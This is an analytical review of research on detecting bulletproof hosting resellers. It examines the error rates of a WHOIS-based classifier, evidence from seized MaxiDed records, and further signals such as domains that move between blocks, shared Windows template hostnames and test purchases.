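The number of flags makes it possible to estimate how rare. If *s* is the share of blocks that the model flags, *r* its recall, *f* its false positive rate and *p* the share of blocks that are really bad, then *s* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*s* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). Here *s* is 10.4%, and the cross-validation gives *r* = 98% and *f* = 1.6%:

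*p* = (0.104 − 0.016) / (0.98 − 0.016) ≈ 9.1%

Given about 17,600 bad blocks and 174,400 clean ones, the model would catch 17,200 of the bad blocks and wrongly flag 2,800 of the clean ones. Only 1.6% of clean blocks would be flagged, but 14% of all flags would be wrong.

This calculation still assumes the model does as well on the whole internet as it did in cross-validation, and the tests on unfamiliar blocks suggest that it doesn't. The table below repeats the calculation with other error rates. The 55% recall comes from the archived ROKSO entries, and the 4.5% false positive rate comes from the popular websites. The 6.3% rate combines all three groups of clean and noisy blocks that the Set B model hadn't trained on.

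| Recall | False positive rate | Bad blocks in the scan | Wrong flags | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.6% | 17,600 | 2,800 | 14% |
| 55% | 1.6% | 31,700 | 2,600 | 13% |
| 55% | 4.5% | 22,500 | 7,600 | 38% |
| 55% | 6.3% | 16,200 | 11,100 | 55% |

Once the number of flags is known, the estimated share that are correct depends heavily on the false positive rate and hardly at all on recall. The two higher false positive rates may be too pessimistic. Some of the popular websites were pirate or adult sites, and on average 3% of the addresses in the flagged blocks were on a blocklist, so the model may have flagged a few of those blocks correctly.

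The same arithmetic explains why the researchers chose Set B for their main study. The Set A model caught twice as many of the purchased blocks, but it flagged 40,000 blocks in the July scan. At its false positive rate of 11.7%, about half of those flags would have been wrong.

Alrwais and colleagues give two estimates of their own, both much lower than 14%. One comes from a manual check of 20 randomly chosen flags, of which one (5%) was wrong. That sample is too small to distinguish 5% from 14%, because if 14% of all flags were wrong, about one in five samples of this size would still contain at most one error. The check is better evidence against 38%, since at that rate only about one sample in a thousand would contain so few errors.

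However, when the researchers couldn't decide whether a flag was right, they replaced the block with another. A bulletproof host leaves evidence such as complaints and malware, but a small honest business may leave nothing for an investigator to find. The discarded blocks were therefore probably harmless more often than the 20 that remained.

The other estimate of the false discovery rate is 4%. The researchers counted the flagged blocks most likely to be mistakes, which were those belonging to universities or to Akamai, those registered before 2000 and those with a single registered domain. They calculated that the rate would be 4% if all 2,612 of these blocks were false positives. But 2,612 is 13% of 20,000 flags, and 7% of the 39,000 blocks flagged over the whole study. A rate of 4% would require about 65,000 flags, more than they report anywhere.

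The count doesn't measure errors, whatever the right denominator is. Some of the 2,612 flags were correct, including the one on a spammer's /28 at ColoCrossing, which had only one registered domain. A harmless block registered in 2010 with 30 customers' domains wouldn't be counted.

The researchers also looked for signs of abuse that the classifier hadn't used directly. They looked up 570 million hostnames and found that far more had stopped working in the flagged blocks than in the clean ones. This is weaker support than it appears, because the classifier selects blocks whose hostnames change quickly, and short-lived hostnames are likely to have stopped working by the time anyone checks.

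Another check raises doubts about the classifier's accuracy. By the end of the study, 78% of the bad blocks in the labelled data had disappeared from WHOIS, compared with only 5.5% of the flagged blocks and 3.3% of the clean ones. Spamhaus had already exposed the labelled blocks, which gave their providers a reason to remove them, and many flagged resellers may not have been caught yet. But the low removal rate could also mean that a fair number of the flagged blocks were harmless.

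### Not every flagged owner was a reseller

Over nine months, the Set B model flagged 39,000 different blocks in 3,200 networks, and 50 of those networks accounted for more than half of the flagged blocks. Peg Tech, an American data centre company, was the most affected, with 2,835 flagged blocks, about half of all its sub-allocations. The researchers found many reports online that it ignored complaints and hosted spammers, independent evidence that agrees with the flags.

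Consumer internet providers also appeared near the top of the list, including AT&T with 785 flagged blocks and Virgin Media with 525. Those were small fractions of what the companies held, and could be false positives or customers with hacked machines. The researchers tried to choose features that would keep the classifier from flagging hacked servers, but they found a few flagged blocks where criminals had controlled many of an honest owner's machines for a long time.

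The researchers tried to classify the 15 owners with the most flagged blocks by visiting their websites. They judged three to be resellers and three not to be. The owner with the most flagged blocks, a South African business internet provider with 361, was one of the three they judged not to be resellers. They couldn't classify the other nine, mostly because the WHOIS record gave no website. A flag shows how a block behaves, but someone still has to find out who runs it and whether they know what their tenants are doing.

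### Detection after 130 days

The researchers ran the classifier on 25 copies of WHOIS, taken ten days apart between December 2015 and August 2016. It flagged 17,000 blocks, 44% of the eventual total, in the first copy. It flagged the rest with an average delay of 130 days. The researchers attribute this delay to passive DNS, because features such as turnover only become informative after enough hostnames have come and gone.

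The 130 days is a rough figure because the researchers don't define exactly when they started counting. If they counted from the first copy of WHOIS, detections spread evenly over the study would average 125 days no matter how fast the classifier was.

A delay of several months matters because providers and resellers replace their blocks, a practice the researchers call recycling. For each network, the researchers counted the blocks that appeared or disappeared between one copy of WHOIS and the next, then divided by the total number of blocks. ColoCrossing's rate was 3.5%, or roughly 245 additions and removals every ten days across about 7,000 blocks.

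Across all networks, the blocks that disappeared had lasted 120 days on average. Many were therefore gone before the classifier would have had enough data to judge them. Blocks from data centres lasted 121 days, compared with 630 for those from internet providers, so the problem is worst among the companies that resellers rent from.

A high recycling rate doesn't prove that a provider is helping criminals. The formula counts new blocks as well as dropped ones, so a growing company that never removes a customer can score as high as one that reshuffles its addresses every month. The length of time each block lasts is more informative:

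| Provider | Recycling rate | Average life of dropped blocks | Blocks flagged | Share of provider's blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Tech | 0% | – | 2,835 | 51% |
| VPS Quan | 0% | – | 413 | 38% |
| Black Lotus | 10% | 500 days | 93 | 94% |
| ColoCrossing | 3.5% | 200 days | 44 | 0.6% |
| IST-AS (bacloud.com) | 19.7% | 45 days | 10 | 12% |

Black Lotus recycled blocks at almost three times ColoCrossing's rate, but its blocks lasted long enough for the classifier to flag nearly all of them. Peg Tech and VPS Quan didn't recycle any blocks. The classifier is best at catching hosts that stay in one place, so its list of the worst providers probably leaves out some of those that move their customers most often.

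### Why so few flags at ColoCrossing?

The classifier flagged only 44 of ColoCrossing's blocks, although the company had a reputation for chronic abuse. Alrwais and colleagues attribute this to recycling and to the company and its parent passing blocks between subsidiaries with separate AS numbers. Each new record restarts the block's history, so evidence has to build up again before the classifier can flag it.

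Recycling can be only part of the explanation, because ColoCrossing's dropped blocks had lasted 200 days on average, longer than the typical delay. The filters must have removed some other blocks. One block held by Hudson Valley Host, a ColoCrossing subsidiary, never reached the classifier because passive DNS had no records for it. When several resellers shared a sub-allocation, honest customers could also dilute a bad one's turnover.

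It is also possible that most of the 7,000 blocks were clean. The classifier flagged a similar share (0.4%) at OVH, a much larger host with a reseller programme, and that figure can be explained without evasion. The researchers say it is unclear whether ColoCrossing's activity was benign or an attempt to evade reputation scores. They also say their method won't work against a provider that actively colludes with its resellers.

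### Later systems

No published study up to December 2026 appears to have repeated the 2017 scan or matched its scale. Noroozian and colleagues showed that the method would be much less effective against MaxiDed, because most of that marketplace's servers had no visible sub-allocation, but they didn't build a replacement. *Beneath the Facade of IP Leasing*, by Liu, Sun and colleagues, presents the closest successor, BlockFinder, which is designed to work without WHOIS.

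BlockFinder has to work out for itself where one customer's addresses end. It assumes that a customer's websites may move between addresses but will stay inside the same block. If two sites swap addresses, for example, the pair of addresses still hosts the same two sites. The system compares the services on every pair of addresses in a range:

- If both addresses have enough data and their services are similar, the pair adds to the block's score.
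- If both have enough data and their services differ, the pair subtracts from it.
- If either has too little data, the pair counts as zero.

It then divides the score by the number of addresses and looks for the boundaries that give the highest total across the range.

The researchers tested this on 122 ranges of size /24 that contained 999 known blocks from FireHOL, a public collection of blocklists. BlockFinder divided the ranges into 968 blocks. In 87% of cases, a known block lay entirely inside an inferred block, but the boundaries matched exactly in only 1.9%. Liu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to FireHOL's incomplete coverage. If they are wrong, the extra addresses belong to somebody else, and a defender who blocks the whole inferred block will cut off those users too.

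To judge a block, BlockFinder builds a graph that links the block to its servers, their domains and the client machines that connect to them. The links to clients record how many connections there were, how long they lasted and how much data passed each way. Investigators can buy access to passive DNS, but usually only network operators have this kind of traffic record. Accuracy fell from 91% to 77% when the researchers removed the graph.

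Those figures come from only 400 labelled blocks, 300 of them malicious, so a system that called everything malicious would be right 75% of the time. BlockFinder also wrongly flagged 13% of the benign blocks, which is a serious weakness in real use. The researchers ran it on about 300,000 addresses at the hosting provider M247, where it found 4,672 blocks and flagged 1,101 of them. If the test data had the same mix as the labelled blocks, BlockFinder's recall was about 92%. With that recall, the calculation used for the 2017 scan gives a false discovery rate of 48%, or about 530 wrong flags.

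The M247 results also cast doubt on one of the features from 2017, the share of a block's addresses that are in use. In nearly half of the flagged blocks, that share was only 40%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the criminals keep the other addresses in reserve so they can move when one is blocklisted. A classifier that treats full use as a sign of bulletproof hosting would rate such blocks as less suspicious.

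Other researchers have gone back to judging domains. *MANTIS* (Deniz, Nabeel and colleagues, 2025) starts each day with about 3,000 new domains that attackers appear to have registered, and uses passive DNS to find other domains recently hosted nearby. A neural network then classifies these using their names and their links to IP addresses, /24 blocks and networks. The system detects about 19,000 new malicious domains a day, often days or weeks before popular blocklists do. This is much faster than waiting 130 days for a block to build up a history.

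MANTIS has 99.7% precision (a false discovery rate of 0.3%), 86.9% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It searches around addresses that hosted malicious domains the same day, where 6.3% of domains were malicious, compared with 0.2% in a general sample of passive DNS. This matters as much as the accuracy figures, because with the same recall and false positive rate, the false discovery rate would be 1.7% around those addresses and 36% in the general sample.

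The concentration exists because attackers reuse their hosting. More than 80% of the addresses that hosted malicious domains on a given day had also done so in the previous week. Deniz and colleagues don't try to identify who rents out those addresses. They also group them by /24 rather than by registered block, so a reseller's /29 would be mixed with its neighbours. Nobody seems to have tried it yet, but an investigator who knew the boundaries from WHOIS could count MANTIS detections inside each sub-allocation, which might reveal a bad reseller earlier than the 2017 features did.

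In their Telegram study, Ricaldi and colleagues looked for sellers' advertisements instead of their servers. Their classifier was also less accurate outside the kind of community it was trained on. Of the messages it labelled as infrastructure advertisements, 84% were correctly labelled in that kind of community and 78% elsewhere. Among sellers in the top quarter by volume, 26% called their service bulletproof, compared with 1% in the bottom quarter. An advertisement doesn't include the server's address, so to connect it with a block, an investigator would still have to get an address from the seller, as the 2017 researchers did.

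## What did MaxiDed's seized records show about these methods?

Researchers rarely know which servers a bulletproof host has sold. Alrwais and colleagues had only 37 addresses that came from sellers. The MaxiDed case allowed a much larger test because the police who shut down the marketplace also seized its servers, and Dutch investigators restored its database. Noroozian and colleagues used these records to check what an outsider would have found about the servers MaxiDed had sold. Fewer than a quarter of the servers they checked had a sub-allocation in WHOIS, and blocklists flagged only a small share of the customers' addresses.

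The records run from January 2011 to May 2018 and seem reliable. Police had tapped the database server for more than two years before the raid, and the intercepted data matched the database. The records have small gaps, mostly from the first two years. For example, 431 of the 14,702 server orders refer to packages that the database doesn't list.

### A retail customer at 394 providers

MaxiDed had no AS and held no IP addresses from a registry. It relied on 14 outside merchants. They copied offers from hosting companies' shops and auction sites, added a markup and ticked boxes for the kinds of abuse they would permit. Customers paid MaxiDed in advance and didn't know a merchant was involved. The merchant then bought the server from the hosting company, and MaxiDed kept 20% of the sale.

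Over seven years, MaxiDed and its merchants offered 56,113 packages. Of these, 14,931 openly permitted some abuse, and customers placed 9,439 orders for them. The public list of permitted activities ranged from adult content to forging the source address of traffic ("spoofing"), which is mainly useful for denial-of-service attacks. Staff left botnet command servers off the list but allowed them if a customer asked. When one customer admitted that a server had been controlling a botnet, and that this might be causing complaints, staff reinstalled the server.

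Noroozian and colleagues looked up the addresses of the servers that the five main suppliers had sold and found 394 upstream providers. The top 15 hosted half of the abuse-permitting servers, and the top 57 hosted 80%. If all 9,439 orders followed that pattern, the top 15 averaged about 315 of these servers each over seven years, and the bottom 337 averaged about six, far too few to affect a network's abuse score.

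Most merchants apparently had no reseller agreement with the providers. A provider saw a merchant as a retail customer renting another server, so it had little reason to register a block of IP addresses in the merchant's name.

### Only 24% had a sub-allocation

Noroozian and colleagues checked this in WHOIS. From the 57 providers that hosted 80% of the abuse-permitting servers, they chose 22 reputable ones that seemed more likely to register their customers. They picked ten of MaxiDed's abuse-permitting servers at random from each provider and read the records by hand. Only 24% of the 220 servers were in a block registered to a downstream customer. None of the records named MaxiDed.

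A classifier that judges sub-allocations can't find a server outside one. If *c* is the share of a host's servers with a visible sub-allocation and *r* is the classifier's recall among those, its overall recall is *c* × *r*. This can't exceed *c*, so even a perfect classifier would have found only 24% of the servers in this sample. With the recall figures from the 2017 classifier's tests, the results would be:

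| Recall where a sub-allocation exists | Where the figure comes from | Servers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | A perfect classifier | 240 |
| 98% | Cross-validation | 235 |
| 55% | Archived ROKSO entries | 132 |
| 33% | Blocks containing the researchers' purchases | 80 |

Even these results are probably too high. The 2017 figures count blocks rather than servers, and they leave out blocks that failed the classifier's filters. Some of the registered customers may have been honest resellers who unknowingly sold to a MaxiDed merchant. If most of such a reseller's tenants were honest, the classifier should label the block clean.

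The ceiling limits only the classifier's recall, not the accuracy of its flags. It doesn't apply to systems such as BlockFinder that infer block boundaries without WHOIS.

### How firm is the 24%?

The 220 servers came from only 22 providers, and a provider that registers one customer probably registers others, so the servers are probably not independent observations. If they were, the 95% confidence interval would be about 19% to 30%. In the extreme case where all ten servers at each provider had the same result, the sample would be equivalent to only 22 independent observations, and the interval would widen to about 11% to 45%. Even at 45%, a perfect classifier would miss more than half of the servers.

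The 24% figure is probably too high for MaxiDed as a whole because of how the providers were chosen. If the other 35 of the 57 providers registered nobody, and all 57 counted equally, the share would fall to about 9%. Nobody checked the remaining 337 providers, which hosted the other fifth of the servers.

The 24% figure might also be too low. Noroozian and colleagues used historical records to identify the providers, but they don't specify whether the manual check used WHOIS as it stood when each customer rented the server. Providers often delete sub-allocations within months, so a later copy would make some registered servers look unregistered.

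The result does not differ sharply from that of the 2017 study, in which WHOIS attributed only about 35% of the blocklisted addresses to a provider's client. However, those addresses weren't limited to bulletproof hosting.

### What the blocklists caught

A defender without registration records can still block individual addresses and domains. Noroozian and colleagues used passive DNS to find the names that pointed to MaxiDed customers' addresses, then compared both with several blocklists. The table gives the results for the list that flagged the most in each year:

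| Year | List | Addresses flagged | Host names flagged | Registered domains flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Clean-MX | 85 of 985 (8.6%) | 185 of 9,902 (1.9%) | 201 of 3,378 (6.0%) |
| 2017 | Spamhaus DBL | 40 of 906 (4.4%) | 644 of 15,494 (4.2%) | 696 of 3,573 (19.5%) |
| 2018, to May | Spamhaus DBL | 20 of 145 (13.8%) | 23 of 416 (5.5%) | 22 of 280 (7.9%) |

Combining the lists wouldn't have helped much. Even with no overlap, the five lists available for 2017 would together have flagged only 72 addresses (7.9%) and 733 host names (4.7%). The changes from year to year mean little, because the researchers had no Spamhaus data for 2016 and no Clean-MX data for 2018.

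These percentages don't measure the blocklists' recall, although the researchers take them as confirmation that blocklists do little to disrupt abuse. Many of the names and addresses would never have qualified for the lists, which cover spam, phishing, malware and botnet command servers. About 45% of the abuse-permitting servers allowed nothing riskier than file sharing, adult content or VPNs. A third of MaxiDed's customers never bought an abuse-permitting server, and some of them were presumably honest. The database records what the seller allowed, not what each tenant did, so it can't be used to calculate the blocklists' true recall.

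The figures are stronger evidence against methods that look for clusters. MaxiDed's customers had at most 72 flagged addresses in 2017, and their servers were scattered over hundreds of providers, so they could have brought few /27s up to the three listings needed to rule out chance.

### Most servers outlasted the complaints

Upstream providers could see more than outsiders, since they received the complaints and knew which account had rented the server. They still shut down only a minority of MaxiDed's servers before the lease ended. Each server in the table appears once, under the riskiest activity its package permitted:

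| Riskiest permitted activity | Median lease | Shut down early | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse permitted | 91 days | 15.7% | 4,831 |
| File sharing, streaming, pirated software, adult content | 92 days | 18.2% | 1,437 |
| Chained VPNs, BitTorrent servers | 90 days | 23.0% | 2,834 |
| Gambling, forum spam, ignoring copyright notices, pharmacies | 61 days | 19.6% | 3,792 |
| Scanning | 46 days | 15.4% | 558 |
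| Spoofing | 31 days | 19.2% | 804 |

Overall, providers shut down about 20% of the abuse-permitting servers early, compared with 16% of the others. The difference is small partly because lease lengths varied. Providers shut down similar shares of spoofing and file-sharing servers early, but the spoofing leases were only a third as long, so providers shut those servers down roughly three times as fast. Customers had adapted by paying for less time in advance.

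Short leases are also a problem for the 2017 classifier, whose delay averages 130 days. Every median lease in the table is shorter than that, although customers extended their leases on between 25% and 36% of the abuse-permitting servers. A reseller's address block can build up a history as its tenants change, but a single server in a provider's general address space isn't part of such a block.

### One very large seller

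MaxiDed may not be typical of bulletproof resellers. It offered 2,921 packages that permitted abuse at the time of the raid, while five hosts from the 2017 study that still seemed to be operating offered between 3 and 55. A small seller with one or two suppliers might be more likely to have a reseller agreement, and therefore a sub-allocation. The 24% is best read as an estimate for marketplaces that buy at retail, not for all bulletproof resellers.

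The records are also more than eight years old. Since then, RIPE NCC has introduced aggregated records, which would tend to lower the ceiling in Europe. The problem probably remains, because the disposable cloud servers that Intel 471 describes are much like the ones MaxiDed's tenants rented.

### A Dutch host's abuse desk

*Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026), the closest later study, uses records that Dutch financial investigators copied from an unnamed hosting company in September 2020. Police and security researchers had called the company bulletproof. Unlike MaxiDed, it had its own data centre and announced its own IP addresses.

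The company's records show that an upstream provider can know which of its resellers attract abuse complaints. The two clients with the most complaints about malware, phishing and password-guessing attacks both resold virtual servers. The company received more than 18,000 reports about the first and never dropped it. It accused the second of selling bulletproof hosting and took its servers offline, but soon resumed doing business with it.

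Bijmans and colleagues also tested some of the outside signs of a rogue network. They compared the company with three other hosts that had bad reputations and three reputable Dutch ones:

- **Short announcements:** 43% of the company's route announcements lasted less than half a year. The reputable hosts had higher shares, from 47% to 81%.
- **Turnover of addresses:** The company's rate was 28%, within the reputable hosts' range of 1% to 43%.
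- **Small blocks:** More than 80% of its announced blocks were /24s, but two of the reputable hosts had a similar share.

MaxiDed and the other hosts with bad reputations gave up large parts of their address space from year to year, while the reputable hosts mostly just added more. This fits with bad hosts rotating blocks to escape blocklists, but seven hosts are too few to set a threshold.

A host's response to abuse complaints is also hard to interpret from outside, because it can depend on who sends them. MaxiDed received 1.3 million abuse reports over nine years and notified the client about only 2.6% of them, or 9.7% excluding copyright complaints. But it passed on 72% of phishing reports from Netcraft, a company that gets phishing sites taken down, and 84% of Spamhaus' reports about botnets. It rarely acted on automated reports from individual servers. An investigator who sent test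 complaints could therefore conclude that the host was responsive or bulletproof, depending on the apparent sender.

Bijmans and colleagues conclude that outside measurements can't establish intent, and they found no sign that the company had set out to enable abuse. They describe a business that did as little as possible about complaints unless one threatened its connections or brought legal trouble. They used the database to link 86% of the abuse reports to the client using the address. They could have repeated the WHOIS test by comparing those clients with the names in WHOIS, but they didn't.

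### CyberBunker and other seizures

German police raided CyberBunker, a bulletproof host in a former NATO bunker, in September 2019. Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld (2021) studied it in *CyberBunker 2.0* using outside data rather than the seized records, though prosecutors' allegations helped them identify its addresses. They examined routing tables from June 2013 to the raid and found that its upstream providers never changed. Checking for frequent changes of upstream provider, ASwatch's main warning sign, would therefore not have detected CyberBunker in those six years.

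Their data also suggests that a bulletproof host may not fill its address space. The researchers found websites on only 207 of the 2,304 addresses (9%) in the three known blocks. CyberBunker's blocks might have failed the 2017 classifier's filter for addresses in use, though passive DNS covers more names than this study's weekly look-ups, which checked only each domain and its "www" address.

More recent cases could provide other tests. The sanctioned host Media Land lost internal files to a hacker in 2025. According to Risky Bulletin's *Hackers leak data from major bulletproof hosting provider*, the files cover past customers, the services they bought and what they hosted. But RIPE NCC's *Media Land LLC* page lists the company as a member in its own name, so its files would be better for testing methods that score whole networks than methods that find hidden resellers.

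Dutch police also took 127 servers of the bulletproof host Zservers offline in February 2025 (Kovacs, 2025, *127 Servers of Bulletproof Hosting Service Zservers Seized by Dutch Police*). The servers alone may not be enough to repeat the MaxiDed test, which needs a list of the addresses the host sold and the dates each customer had them.

A seizure in October 2026 may have produced such a list. Dutch police took dozens of servers belonging to an unnamed bulletproof host from a data centre in Limburg and say they now have information on more than 3,000 customers, according to *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (Gore-Langton, 2026). If that information includes addresses and dates, researchers could compare it with archived WHOIS records and get a ceiling for a host that was operating in 2026.

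## What can be detected when the registry shows no reseller?

When researchers checked WHOIS records for servers sold through the MaxiDed marketplace, none of the records named MaxiDed. To find a seller like that, an investigator needs evidence that doesn't depend on registration. Websites that change IP addresses at the same time can point to a common host, and so can servers copied from one template. An investigator can also buy a server and see where it is hosted. The upstream provider has the best evidence, because the reseller is its customer, but many providers don't look for abuse.

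### Domains that move together

A reseller who gives up a block has to move its tenants, and their domain names then point to new addresses. Anyone with access to passive DNS can see this happen. Alrwais and colleagues searched for such moves among the blocks that their classifier had flagged:

1. **Compare the blocks.** For each pair, they checked whether hostnames from one block later appeared in the other.
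2. **Link them.** If more than half of one block's hostnames had moved to the other, they linked the two.
3. **Form groups.** All blocks connected by a chain of links made up one group.

Suppose block A has 20 hostnames and 12 of them later appear in block B. That is 60%, so A and B are linked. If 18 of B's 30 hostnames then move to block C, all three blocks form a group, even if none of A's hostnames reached C.

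The researchers found 592 groups. These are five of the large ones:

| Blocks | Hostnames | Registered domains | Networks | First and last seen | Researchers' description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 841 | 52 | 3 | January 2011 – May 2016 | Spyware command servers |
| 33 | 3,713 | 3,713 | 1 | April 2015 – September 2016 | Names in one pattern |
| 14 | 12,352 | 754 | 2 | January – August 2016 | Names in one pattern |
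| 8 | 186 | 32 | 3 | April 2014 – July 2016 | Mobile command servers |
| 6 | 9,347 | 6,708 | 1 | April 2015 – September 2016 | Fast flux |

The largest group spanned 35 blocks in three networks, with records at both ARIN and RIPE NCC. A score for any one block or network would have covered only part of it.

Domain names that move together probably have the same host or the same owner, and the two are easy to confuse. In two groups, every name followed one pattern, such as a six-digit number followed by .xyz. Alrwais and colleagues think each group more likely belonged to a single private customer than to a bulletproof host, because a host with many tenants should have varied names.

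An honest hosting company that changes data centres would produce the same graph. The researchers reduced this risk by including only flagged blocks, but any harmless blocks the classifier had flagged could still end up in the groups. Using flagged blocks also meant that the published version still relied on WHOIS for block boundaries. An investigator without those records could use /24s instead, though a /24 may include several customers. Single addresses would work badly, because an address with one website would be linked to another whenever the site's owner changed hosts.

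The method also misses some resellers. A reseller who divides block A's 20 names evenly among three new blocks would send at most seven (35%) to each, too few to create a link. Many names also disappear too soon to follow. Of the 260 million hostnames in the flagged blocks, 87.7% lasted one day on average. But in a partial count, 1.6 million hostnames had moved between at least two flagged blocks, and these survived for 6.7 months on average.

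Some criminal servers have no domain name. Silent Push tracks nearly one million IP addresses that it attributes to bulletproof hosts, and fewer than half have active websites. Most of the others run command servers or illicit proxy and VPN services, which typically have no domains pointing to them. The share of addresses without active websites may differ for resellers, because most of the hosts Silent Push tracks have their own networks.

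### Servers copied from one template

Servers without domain names may still have computer names. Many rented Windows servers accept connections through the Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP), which lets tenants control them remotely. Before anyone logs in, the server sends a certificate that usually contains its computer name. Windows generates a random name during installation, but if a host installs Windows once and copies that installation for every customer, all the copies can have the same name. Companies such as Censys and Shodan scan the whole internet and record these certificates, so an outsider can search for every server with a given name.

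Microsoft's *Inside RedVDS* (2026) describes RedVDS, a reseller exposed by investigators that had sold cheap Windows servers for cryptocurrency since 2019. It had no data centres and rented servers from at least five hosting companies in the United States, Canada, Britain, France and the Netherlands. Its website named a fictitious company supposedly governed by Bahamian law.

Microsoft's investigators started from the attacks and found stolen passwords, phishing kits and bulk mailing programs on Windows machines that all seemed to come from one installation. RedVDS had made a single Windows Server 2022 image and copied it automatically for each order. Every server that Microsoft identified had the computer name WIN-BUNS25TD77J, and most also shared an ID that pointed to a single trial licence. The investigators linked more than 7,300 IP addresses to the service. In one 30-day period, these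 addresses hosted over 3,700 domains with names that imitated real companies.

An outsider with scan data could have found the computer name. The licence and installation IDs are harder to get because they appear in the records of a software maker or security company, not in a scan. Together, these identifiers are good evidence that one business built the servers, but not that every tenant was a criminal.

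Microsoft considered the repeated name suspicious because "legitimate cloud providers randomize hostnames", but many smaller hosts evidently don't. In late 2025, Sophos investigated ransomware attacks from machines named WIN-J9D866ESIJ2 or WIN-LIVFRVQFMKO. Both names had also appeared in unrelated attacks, including some by the Conti and LockBit ransomware groups, which suggested that the criminals shared a supplier. But on 19 December 2025, Shodan listed 3,645 servers with the first name and 7,937 with the second, at many hosting companies.

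The names came from VMmanager, a commercial program that hosting companies use to create virtual machines. Its maker, ISPsystem, supplies ready-made Windows images with the computer name already set. Sophos confirmed this by renting a server from a host that used the program; the server was named WIN-J9D866ESIJ2. Sophos got the same result with a trial copy of VMmanager in its laboratory. It then found 14 such names in ISPsystem's images, and the four most common accounted for over 95% of the servers it could see. Criminals had used servers with all four names, as had thousands of customers with no known connection to them.

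This undermines some earlier investigations. A 2023 investigation that Censys cites as a success started from the hostname WIN-LIVFRVQFMKO and linked about 8,000 servers to Conti and LockBit affiliates. That is close to the total number of servers with ISPsystem's default hostname for one version of Windows. Censys also concluded that WIN-J9D866ESIJ2 "most likely represents an attacker-controlled Windows template", though it said there could be another explanation.

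It based that conclusion partly on how similar the servers were. Of the 2,531 servers with the name, 2,162 had identical network settings, and about half had only the remote desktop port open. But copies of any image, commercial or criminal, would be expected to have identical settings, so the match doesn't independently confirm that one group controls the servers. A few of the servers also had publicly readable folders with tools for controlling bots and guessing passwords, which is strong evidence about those servers but not about the others.

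Censys tries to exclude ordinary templates. It looks for names that recur on many addresses but in few networks, and for /24s where at least ten servers share a name. It then checks whether honeypots have recorded attacks from those servers. This did not exclude WIN-J9D866ESIJ2, perhaps because its servers were concentrated at one notorious host. Censys recommends that companies block servers by computer name regardless of the owner's intent. Blocking a default ISPsystem name would also block honest customers of every host that uses the image.

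Template names are more reliable for following a host that is already known. After the EU sanctioned Stark Industries in May 2025, its servers gradually moved from AS 44477 to a new network, AS 209847, which traded as THE Hosting. Censys counted servers with each of six template names and found that as a name became rarer in the old network, it became more common in the new one at a similar rate. Three of the six were ISPsystem defaults, so their growth in the new network could have come from new customers. The other three are not on Sophos' list, so they are better evidence that the same business had moved.

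RedVDS's computer name isn't on the list either, which supports Microsoft's conclusion. Before accusing a reseller, an investigator should check whether a repeated name comes with commercial software, ideally by installing the software or renting from an unrelated host that uses it. Even a good match may stop working, because a reseller who learns of the method can have each copy generate a new name.

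Naming companies based on such links can also harm innocent ones. In February 2026, after a company complained, Sophos withdrew its mistaken suggestion that the company had a business relationship with a seller of bulletproof servers.

### Buying a server

A test purchase is the most direct way to connect a seller with an address. It works even if the server has no domain name and the block has no registered customer. Many of the addresses that Alrwais and colleagues obtained from sellers were in rogue networks or in blocks that a provider managed directly, so a search for bad sub-allocations would have missed them.

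If the buyer keeps the advertisement, the conversation and the payment record, the purchase can show which seller controlled an address on a given date and what that seller would allow there. It can also reveal that two brands belong to one business, as the researchers found with Outlawservers and BPservers.

A purchase proves much less about the surrounding block than about the server bought. In one of the researchers' cases, the block belonged to Amazon. Buying more servers doesn't entirely solve this problem, because they all come from the seller's stock and so don't sample the rest of the block. Ten purchased addresses in one /24 would show that the seller controlled at least 3.9% of it, but the other 246 could belong to the same seller or to honest customers.

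A buyer could learn more by also scanning the addresses around the purchased server. If the server has an unusual computer name or certificate and 60 neighbouring addresses share it, the seller probably runs those too. Nobody appears to have tested this on resellers' blocks, and it would fail if the name were an ISPsystem default.

The holder of the address block may also know nothing about the seller. M3AAWG, an industry group that works against online abuse, notes that resellers can sell to other resellers, which puts more parties between the holder and the seller and can delay the response to complaints. Some bulletproof hosts put proxies in front of their servers, so the address a buyer sees may not be the server's own.

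Purchases also have practical limits. They give money to criminals, so the researchers had their university review the plan. Sellers can refuse buyers they suspect. Each purchase reveals only a few addresses, while RedVDS had more than 7,300.

### What the upstream provider can see

The upstream provider has a customer account for every server it rents out, so it can see who signed up, how they paid, what other servers they rent and which complaints those servers attracted. It can also record how much traffic each server exchanges and with which addresses. An outsider has to infer that two distant addresses belong to one reseller, but the provider can look this up unless the reseller opened several accounts.

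These records still don't identify the tenants. The provider knows who the reseller is, but only the reseller might know who the tenants are. RedVDS's terms of service said it kept no activity logs, so its upstream providers might have had better traffic records than RedVDS did.

Outsiders can sometimes get such information through the courts, though few investigators have the money to sue. Microsoft filed civil lawsuits in the United States and Britain to seize RedVDS's domains and obtain information about its operators and users, according to Chambers in *Microsoft moves against global cybercrime service linked to millions in fraud losses*. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals* explains that Microsoft went to a British court because a provider based in Britain hosted the infrastructure. This was the company's first such civil action outside the United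 States.

Complaint history is useful only if the complaints reach the provider. Alrwais and colleagues report that many cheaper providers had largely left complaint handling to their resellers. A bulletproof reseller would then handle the complaints about its own tenants.

Providers that do receive complaints can also fall behind. *Spam Wars* (Anfalovas, 2024) describes how this happened at the address broker IPXO, where Anfalovas is an engineering manager. IPXO monitored the reputation of its addresses during and after each lease. As its business grew, it received more abuse reports, mostly about spam. Resolving a case took a long time and often achieved nothing. Spamhaus listed IPXO's addresses faster than the company could resolve the listings.

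### Monitoring for performance

Many ordinary hosts don't use their records to look for abuse. For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies between August 2024 and June 2025 to learn why hosts so often fail to fix security problems that outsiders report.

Companies that owned their hardware typically monitored network activity, memory and other resources, but mainly to keep the service running. If a hacked or abusive customer didn't disrupt the service or use too much capacity, the company often didn't notice. A phishing page uses very little network capacity or memory. One hosting company owner said, "our infrastructure does not care about phishing". Companies that rented their hardware often relied on their own provider's monitoring tools, and a few relied mainly on customers to report problems.

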